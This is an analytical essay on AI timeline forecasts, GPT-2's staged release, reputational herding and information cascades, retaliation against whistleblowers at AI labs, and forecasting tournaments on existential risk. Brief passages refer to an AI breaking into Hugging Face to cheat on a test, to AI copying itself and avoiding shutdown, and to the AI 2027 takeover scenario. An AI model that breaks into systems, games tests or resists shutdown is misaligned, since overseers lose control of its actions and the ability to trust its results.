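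Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date, but puts the chance of the prediction coming true at around 6%. The post says the prediction would have been better with a more precise definition and with forecasts of what would happen along the way. Outsiders could have used those interim forecasts to begin checking the prediction well before 2027.

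### "AI 2027" and its moving dates

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called "AI 2027". In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and in one of two endings they kill everyone by mid-2030. JD Vance, the US vice president, appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview the next month.

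The group has published what its members believed and when. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland thought AI had a 50% chance of being at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

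| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The wider field changed its mind in much the same way. Wiblin (2026) recalls that short AI timelines became popular across the AI world in early 2025, after the first reasoning models came out, but that by the end of the year people expected longer timelines than they had before the shift.

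Critics took the later dates as a refutation. Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that human-level AI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was", and that the economy was being rebuilt around a myth. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline for the end of humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the date for AI that programs by itself had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that the group now expected superintelligence in 2034.

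The AI Futures Project objected that several such articles had compared the authors' most likely single year, 2027, with a median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. The most likely year can come well before the median when the remaining probability is spread over many later years. Some articles also presented results based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's. Measured the same way both times, Kokotajlo's date had moved by about two and a half years.

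The title *AI 2027* had invited the confusion, though. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors, said at the time that Kokotajlo's date had already slipped to 2028. The scenario kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and partly because changing it would have been annoying. The post suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. Marcus had also called the reasoning behind the forecast thin from the start, an objection that doesn't depend on the date.

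The AI 2027 scenario was detailed enough to check early. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that the measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted speed, a figure later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the rapid takeoff that the scenario put in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but other people could check the numbers. Anyone who followed them would have concluded that the scenario was running late, not that it was fantasy.

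The group then moved its dates earlier three times. In April 2026, it cited faster progress in programming than it had expected. The August change was slight. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was probably responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the original scenario. Less than three months before the update, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than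 a 4% chance. All of them now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

A sponsor who had stopped listening in January would have missed all of this. The November forecast may still be wrong. METR's estimate was uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that many skeptics remain. When forecasts move by years within a few months, officials have good reason not to plan around any single date. A government that prepared for a range of dates would have needed to change little after either revision.

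### Who underestimated AI?

Looking at many forecasters is a fairer test than following one group. On 24 October 2026, Todd (2026) scored predictions from the previous eighteen months, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
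| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
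| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-term questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months. His own forecasts for the two test scores were higher than most forecasters' but still far too low.

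Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the result favors his view. His figure for AI revenue may also turn out too high, and he agrees with most forecasters that AI hasn't yet had large effects on employment or economic output. None of the questions was about danger. Still, the pattern is strong evidence against an institution that ignored warnings about AI because it assumed the technology was overhyped.

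AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions, gives a less flattering count. By August, five of its twelve predictions had come due, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures included Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that radiologists would soon be obsolete and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* likewise cites past errors as a reason to doubt people who make bold forecasts now.

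The two counts can both be right, because the first measures how fast AI moved compared with general expectations and the second measures whether famous people met their own deadlines. Scoring forecasts only as hits or misses treats a prediction that came true a year late the same as one that was completely wrong. That may be a fair way to judge a promise to deliver a product, but it is a poor way to judge a warning, because someone told to expect a flood this year would still have been better off moving if the flood came next year.

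### Was the GPT-2 warning premature?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text, but declined to release the full version. It said that people might use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University built and published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the full model in November, and by then it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

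Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger for publicity and made its results harder to check. GPT-2 has been a standard example of crying wolf ever since, and the quiet nine months seem to support that. But OpenAI had given no probability of misuse, and had said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It presented the staged release partly as practice for more capable models. The warning was probably wrong about GPT-2 itself, but it was roughly right about the technology, since within a few years people were using more capable models for spam, fake reviews and fraud on a large scale.

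Whether OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 counts as a false alarm depends on what OpenAI was claiming. The evidence that GPT-2 itself would do serious harm was weak, but there was good evidence that laboratories should learn to check for misuse before releasing a model, and the nine-month delay did little harm. The episode may still have made later warnings less credible. Anthropic had a stronger case when it described its unreleased Mythos model in 2026, because it could point to security flaws that the affected software's developers could verify.

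### Do institutions respond only to shocks?

Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". If he was right, waiting for sponsors to accept a forecast may be pointless, and forecasters should prepare for the event that will persuade those sponsors.

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is often used as an example. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime research, proposed a national foundation for science with a first budget of $33.5 million. Congress gave it $3.5 million for its first full year. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and within a year Congress had passed a major law to fund education. By 1959 the foundation's budget had tripled.

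Specialists learned fairly little from Sputnik about Soviet ability, since the Soviet Union had announced a successful test of a long-range missile that August. But everyone saw the satellite and knew that everyone else had seen it. In that way it was like the news that lets Abreu and Brunnermeier's traders sell at the same time. Bush's forecast was still useful, because it had led to the creation of the foundation, which was ready to spend the money when it came.

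For AI, the weakness of relying on a shock is that it may come too late. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Institutions could not learn from that event. A smaller accident might come first, but they would still need time to respond. Congress took eleven months to pass its education law after Sputnik. At that speed, a law responding to a serious AI accident in January 2027 would pass in December, by which time Lifland and colleagues expect AI to have overtaken the best human researchers.

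People can also draw the wrong lesson from a shock. After Sputnik, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor and demanded more weapons, but by 1961 US intelligence had found that the United States was well ahead. After a serious AI accident, a government could similarly decide to build more powerful systems before a rival does. People may also disagree about what the lesson is. Someone who fears an AI takeover can see the break-in at Hugging Face as an early sign of one, while Yann LeCun sees a badly designed test.

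The historical evidence that shocks change policy is also weaker than it looks, because people remember the disasters that led to reform and forget those that changed nothing. To test the claim properly, a researcher would have to choose shocks by severity, without knowing what followed, and then count how many changed policy. They would also need a list of well-supported forecasts that no shock had yet confirmed, to see how often institutions acted on those.

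## What does dissent cost the person who voices it?

A person with secure funding and enough time may still keep a warning to themselves, because being publicly wrong can damage a career, or even end it if nobody else made the same mistake. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, clients judge a manager by results. Real clients also compare managers with one another, which gives experts a reason to agree with each other even when their own evidence suggests otherwise.

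### Why it is safer to be wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explain how managers who care about their reputations can rationally copy each other and ignore what they know. Their argument depends on able people tending to have similar information, while less able people make unrelated mistakes. In *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides on the model, Moreno de Barreda (2011) writes that smart people "observe a piece of the same truth". An expert who makes a mistake alone therefore looks incompetent, even though the same mistake would look unavoidable if several experts made it.

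Suppose a minister asks two advisers, one after the other, whether a new AI system is safe. Before any evidence comes in, the system is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Each adviser is equally likely to be able or poor, and nobody knows which, not even the advisers themselves. An able adviser's private evidence is right 80% of the time, and a poor adviser's is right 50% of the time. If both advisers are able, they see the same evidence. The first adviser reports that the system is safe, but the second adviser's evidence points to danger.

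The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the second adviser still puts the chance of danger at 50%. The minister will eventually learn the truth and reassess how likely it is that the second adviser is able. The table shows this updated probability if the minister takes both reports as honest.

| Second adviser's report | System was dangerous | System was safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that it is safe | 46% | 65% | 56% |
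| Warns of danger | 53% | 13% | 33% |

The 13% comes from the ways a lone false alarm can happen. If the system is safe, the chance that the first adviser sees safety and the second sees danger is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 when only the first is able, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 when only the second is, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when neither is. It never happens when both are able. The chance that the second adviser is able is therefore

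0.10 / (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.25) = 13%

A second adviser who cares only about reputation will agree with the first. If the system is dangerous, the second adviser has hidden correct evidence, and the minister has heard two experts call the system safe. A shrewd minister will realize that the second adviser would have agreed in any case, and will learn nothing from the agreement. The second adviser's reputation then stays at 50%, which is better than 33%. The adviser would need to be about 92% sure of the danger before risking a warning.

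John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". In this example, being right alone is still better for an adviser's reputation, but only slightly, at 53% compared with 46% for being wrong with the others. It may take many years to find out whether a warning of an AI catastrophe was right. Until then, the minister knows only that the advisers disagreed, and the dissenter's reputation stays at 33% even if the warning was right.

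Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding requires able people to have similar information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the model, that it usually doesn't. If the advisers' evidence is independent, the second adviser's reputation in the example averages 45% whether they agree or warn, so honesty doesn't hurt it. But the two averages are equal only when danger and safety start out equally likely. If everyone initially puts the chance that the system is safe at 60%, the second adviser's reputation averages 48% after agreeing and 42% after warning. An adviser may therefore stay quiet just because most people already doubt the danger.

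Skeptics can face the same pressure to stay quiet. In a research group where everyone expects a catastrophe, the person whose evidence suggests that the danger is small has the most to lose. Agreement among people who warn about AI, or among people who dismiss the warnings, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if they depend on each other's good opinion.

### Copying without fear

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that people may ignore their own evidence even when nobody would punish them for disagreeing. In an information cascade, people rationally copy those who decided before them.

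Suppose officials in many countries decide, one after another, whether to adopt a precaution against some AI risk, and that the precaution is worthwhile. Each official has private evidence that is right two times in three. They can see what earlier officials decided, but not why. When the evidence on each side is equally strong, they toss a coin.

The first official follows their own evidence. If the second official's evidence agrees with the first one's decision, the second does the same. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and the second official tosses a coin. After two decisions, the possible results are:

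both adopt: 2/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/9

both reject: 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/9

one of each: 2/9

If the first two officials both reject the precaution, the third has good reason to reject it too. Two rejections are 2.5 times as likely when a precaution is useless as when it is worthwhile. If the third official's own evidence favors the precaution, that only halves the odds against it, to 1.25 to 1, so the third still rejects it. The fourth official learns nothing from the third's rejection, because the third would have rejected the precaution whatever the third's own evidence was. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them.

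If the first two officials disagree, their decisions cancel out and the next two start afresh. The chance that everyone ends up rejecting a worthwhile precaution is therefore

(2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%

An official deciding alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so hundreds of decisions are hardly more reliable than one. If 101 officials shared their evidence and followed the majority of it, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

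Because a cascade depends on the evidence of so few people, one public finding can break it. Suppose a thousand officials have rejected the precaution when a public investigation finds in its favor. Such investigations are right 65% of the time, slightly less often than each official's private evidence. The odds against the precaution still fall from 2.5:1 to about 1.35:1. An official whose own evidence favors the precaution will now adopt it, so later officials can again learn from others' decisions.

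Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private evidence is right three times in four, 81% of sequences settle on the right choice without any public information. An average of one public finding per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. They also show that a cascade starts at once if the best-informed person decides first. A committee that hears its most respected expert first may therefore learn little from the others.

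Cascades are rarer in financial markets. Romano explains in the review *Informational cascades in financial economics* that prices there adjust to what each trade reveals. Heavy buying makes a share more expensive, so someone with bad news about it has more reason to sell. An official who disagrees with the consensus about AI has no similar incentive to speak up as more people join it. Even so, the model probably overstates how stable cascades are. In laboratory versions of the game they seldom last, because some players follow their own evidence anyway. Officials can also ask each other for reasons, which the players in the model can't do.

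Publicity can also correct a mispricing when informed traders have failed to correct it by betting against it. *Outsized Arbitrage* (Makarov, 2020) describes how Bruno Iksil, a trader at JPMorgan Chase, built a position of more than $150 billion in credit derivatives by March 2012 and distorted their prices. Other traders recognized the mispricing and bet against it, but they couldn't correct it until some of them or their colleagues told the press about his trades. The bank then had to unwind the position and lost $6.2 billion. The correction depended on somebody being willing to disclose what they knew, although this wasn't a cascade, since the other traders were opposing Iksil rather than copying him.

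### What happened to people who exposed fraud

The best evidence on how disclosing wrongdoing harms the person who does it comes from corporate fraud, where a court case or settlement often shows that the wrongdoing was real. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first revealed the fraud, then traced what happened to those people.

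| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Of the 17 who gave their names, 14 lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or ended up with very different duties |
| Analysts | 14% | No more promotions than other analysts, but fewer demotions |
| Journalists | 13% | 18% won a promotion within a year, against 10% of comparable colleagues |
| Auditors | 10% | More likely to lose the client, with no clear gain in new ones |

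The Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of American financial markets, exposed only 7% of the frauds. Employees had the best information and, judging by these results, the most to lose by sharing it. They concealed their names in 10 of the 27 cases they exposed.

Half of the analysts who exposed a fraud already appeared in a leading magazine's ranking of the best in their industry, compared with about 10% of other analysts covering the same companies. Dyck and colleagues suggest that only people with established reputations can make such an accusation credibly. Being wrong may also harm them less, as the model of reputational herding would suggest.

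The figure of 14 out of 17, usually given as 82% and now a standard warning to whistleblowers, comes from a very small sample and relies partly on the employees' own allegations. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) covers up to 1,168 employees who had sued companies for defrauding the US government. In their lawsuits, more than a third said the company had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. Yet among 89 whose careers could be followed online, 52% found a job at least as good as the old one, typically within about a year. Another 21% became self-employed, and only 10% went to a worse job.

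Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex, similar age and similar position. Even ten years later, the whistleblowers earned $5,500 to $6,500 (7–9%) less per year, though these figures are only estimates based on the typical income in the neighborhoods where they lived. Whistleblowers who were ordinary employees bore most of the loss. On average, the rewards available under American law would more than cover it. The study found no meaningful difference in divorces or other social consequences.

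People who speak up therefore seem to suffer serious harm, but it seldom ruins them. Neither study shows what would have happened to the employees who kept quiet if they had spoken up, and they may have kept quiet because they had more to lose. Some people may also have made their accusations because the company had already dismissed them. Someone who warns about AI usually has a weaker legal position than a fraud whistleblower, because building a dangerous system may not break any law.

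### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes passages under which even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. According to the company's separation letter, quoted by the blogger Hasnain, employees had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain" their vested units, which were shares in OpenAI's future profits that they had already earned. Business Insider reports that such equity can be worth millions of dollars to people who accepted lower salaries in return for it.

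Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on "AI 2027", left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would give up that much to be free to criticize a former employer, and those who would are more likely to have something serious to say.

OpenAI didn't dispute that the terms existed. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, whose signature was on the separation letter, said the terms dated from 2019 and his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, he hadn't known about the provision, and he was embarrassed by it. On 23 May, the company told former employees it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former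 Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

What Altman knew about OpenAI's exit terms is still in dispute. Business Insider reports that in April 2023 he signed documents setting up the company that handled OpenAI's equity, and that the documents gave this company almost unlimited power over former employees' holdings. His signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the passages granting that power. In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied" to employees about his knowledge of the exit terms. Fortune (2025) reports that Markov was one of twelve former employees who asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and that he was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

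OpenAI is not known to have taken equity from any employee, but the threat didn't have to be carried out to work. While the agreements were secret, an outsider who heard no complaints from people leaving OpenAI might reasonably have concluded that they had none. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, argues that the company kept hundreds of former employees from criticizing it and concealed this from most of its staff. It also notes that few people had publicly confirmed that they had been released from the agreements, but this is weak evidence that the ban still applied to everyone else, because people with no wish to criticize OpenAI had little reason to announce that they could.

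### The "right to warn" letter and later departures

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier laboratories published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that their employers knew much more about the risks than the public did, and that laws protecting whistleblowers were inadequate because they cover illegal acts. They asked the companies to make four commitments:

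- not to ban criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding money that people had already earned
- to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body
- to let them raise concerns in public if they protected trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees signed anonymously, as did two of the former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signatory then working at an AI lab who gave his name. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed out that employees already had an anonymous hotline.

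Public dissent later became more common. In one week in February 2026, safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Hours earlier, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, had written that for the first time "I am asking myself if things are moving too fast", though he wasn't sure. *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes both. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He wanted safeguards like those at nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (Bloomberg, 2026).

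These were opinions about the general danger and revealed few secrets. Signing a joint statement such as *Pacing the Frontier* is also less risky than warning alone, because the signatories would share any mistake.

### When OpenAI fired its safety researchers

Employees can still lose their jobs for sharing information with outsiders. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for what it called a leak. He said he had sent a harmless safety document to outside researchers for comment, and that he had earlier angered managers by writing to the board about poor security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

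A similar dispute followed the break-in at Hugging Face. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI also said that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

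The researchers deny that they did anything outside their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by people, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and had reported it within minutes.

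Balesni's and Wang's accounts appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. All three support AI whistleblowers, and they see the firings as proof that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct. They note that two days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which the company promised to work with an independent evaluator.

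Both sides agree that OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, and that its stated reason was how they handled information. Outsiders cannot tell from the public statements whether that was the real reason. A company that works on dangerous technology has good reasons to control its secrets, and it may be unable to defend a dismissal in detail without revealing them. The same secrecy would protect a company that had fired people for being too frank.

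How the firings affect other employees depends on what those employees believe happened. The researchers said in their open letter that the firings had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). This is an allegation too, but outsiders could partly check it. If it is right, METR and other evaluators should find OpenAI's staff less forthcoming than before.

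### Does raising the alarm now pay?

A critic could reasonably say that predicting catastrophe is now a career, since some of the people and groups who warned about AI risk have done well. Kokotajlo's scenario became famous, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund within months of his dismissal, Markov found work at a rival lab, and Redwood Research has attracted large grants.

The examples are a biased sample, because people who lost a job and disappeared from view don't come to mind. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with similar coworkers, but no study has done this for AI dissenters. Still, even a few well-known successes could encourage others to speak, and some of those people may exaggerate.

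Criticizing OpenAI has clearly become less risky for former employees who don't reveal secrets, since they no longer stand to lose their vested equity. Dissent has probably also become less risky for senior researchers with other job offers and for people whose reputations could survive a mistake. Paul Christiano criticized OpenAI even as he joined its board, and Clark expressed his doubts while a vice-president.

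The penalty for dissent has fallen much less for employees who know something specific and want to keep their jobs. An engineer who resigns over the general pace of AI can find an audience and perhaps a sponsor. One who shows an outside investigator an internal test result may lose their job and access to further results, and will struggle to prove that the disclosure was justified. If the findings of the fraud studies apply here, junior staff will lose the most. Yet a test result made public could break a cascade, while another opinion about the pace of AI probably couldn't.

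When dissenters have less to lose, each warning also becomes less informative. Suppose that 100 employees have strong evidence of a danger and another 100 have weak evidence. If they have a lot to lose by speaking up, perhaps 20 of the first group and 2 of the second will do it, so 91% of the warnings rest on strong evidence. If speaking up brings attention and job offers, perhaps 80 and 40 will do it. That is four times as many people with strong evidence, but only 67% of the warnings now rest on it, so listeners have more reason to doubt each one.

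## Can outsiders tell which of the disagreeing experts are right?

When an engineer warns a minister about a danger, the engineer can only explain it. Even a minister who has no doubt that the engineer is honest must decide whether the engineer is right, usually after another expert has said the opposite. Few people study AI risk closely, so almost everyone who makes decisions about AI is in the minister's position.

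In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Markus Brunnermeier (2026), who wrote the model of bubbles with Dilip Abreu, describes why explaining can fail. Under asymmetric information, both sides describe the world in the same way, but one has facts that the other lacks. Two bond traders may disagree about the next interest-rate decision, yet each knows what the other means by a rise. Under what he calls asymmetric understanding, one side can predict how the other will respond, while the other's best picture of the first is systematically wrong. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators took for a mistake. They had all the facts, since they could see the whole board, but they misread the move until they had worked out its logic.

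Brunnermeier is writing about AI agents and the people who deal with them, so applying the idea to experts and officials, who at least share a language, is a stretch. He also discusses a related idea that fits better, unawareness, which means that a possibility is missing altogether from someone's picture of a problem. An official who thinks of AI as software that answers questions may never have considered that a program could break into another company to cheat on a test. More facts about how often the software answers correctly won't make the official aware of that possibility.

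Societies normally get around this by trusting experts. Brunnermeier considers that trust justified if somebody understands each part of the problem and institutions can evaluate the experts' performance, detect lapses and impose consequences. Nobody explained how aspirin works until 1971, but doctors could see what it did to patients after it went on sale in 1899. No institution can yet evaluate how well anyone predicts human extinction.

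Even the probabilities that experts give may not mean the same thing. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. Two experts who agree on everything about this die could report 17% and 67%, if one counts only the stars known to exist and the other counts every side that might have one. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance matters more in AI risk than randomness does, so a single probability isn't always the best way to express the risk.

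### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid people on both sides to try to persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of risk. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and also explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

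Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster for accuracy. For questions beyond 2030, participants therefore also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. The table shows the median forecasts about AI, as reported by Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute. About 30 AI experts answered these questions.

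| Forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| The same, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| The same, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

Months of discussion hardly changed these views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when a wrong forecast can't embarrass them for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

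That counts somewhat against the warners. So does the finding that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts saw less danger themselves. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. But someone can predict other people's forecasts accurately and still share their errors. The top fifth was also only five people, and superforecasters scored well mainly because they could predict other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

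The stalemate also has more ordinary explanations. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants complained that replies often took more than a week and that their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also weren't a cross-section of their fields, since 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave their answers as odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the answer format affected the tournament's participants less.

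Still, the two groups mostly agreed on what to do with extra resources. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide another $10,000, or the time of another 100 researchers, among different risks. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they had to allocate $50 billion from scratch, in the survey after the tournament. A 0.38% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to an expected 30 million deaths, so a sponsor could accept the lower figure and still fund work on AI safety. A government deciding whether to halt AI development has a harder choice, because halting it would also mean giving up large benefits. Its decision may well depend on whether the risk is 0.38% or eight times higher.

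### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had suggested the worried experts. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The typical skeptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried expert 31.

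According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median worried expert put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25% at the start and 20% at the end. The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. The results appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

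Each side could summarize the other's case well, so they weren't simply misunderstanding each other. But one reader noticed that the worried group began its own summary by saying that survival requires many things to go right, and the skeptics left this out when they described that group's position.

They also agreed on more than their forecasts suggest. Both groups saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried experts expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from what happened when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents and large mammals died out. Both observations are true and both groups knew them, but they disagreed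 about which one was relevant to AI.

The participants then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible. One of the strongest was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. By the participants' own estimates, the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical worried expert and a typical skeptic by 1.2 points, or about 5%.

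It isn't surprising that one test does so little. Suppose both sides agree that an alarming result is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. After seeing that result, a skeptic who had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% should raise it to 1.2%, and a worried expert who had put it at 20% should raise it to 71%. Both would have responded correctly, yet the gap between them would have grown from about 20 percentage points to 70. To bring the skeptic up to 20%, the result would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't.

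Researchers who work with their opponents also fairly often fail to agree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of such researchers. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their mind, 24% that nobody had, and 41% that it was complicated. But these researchers can often run a study together and look at the result, while experts who disagree about the year 2100 cannot yet observe what will happen.

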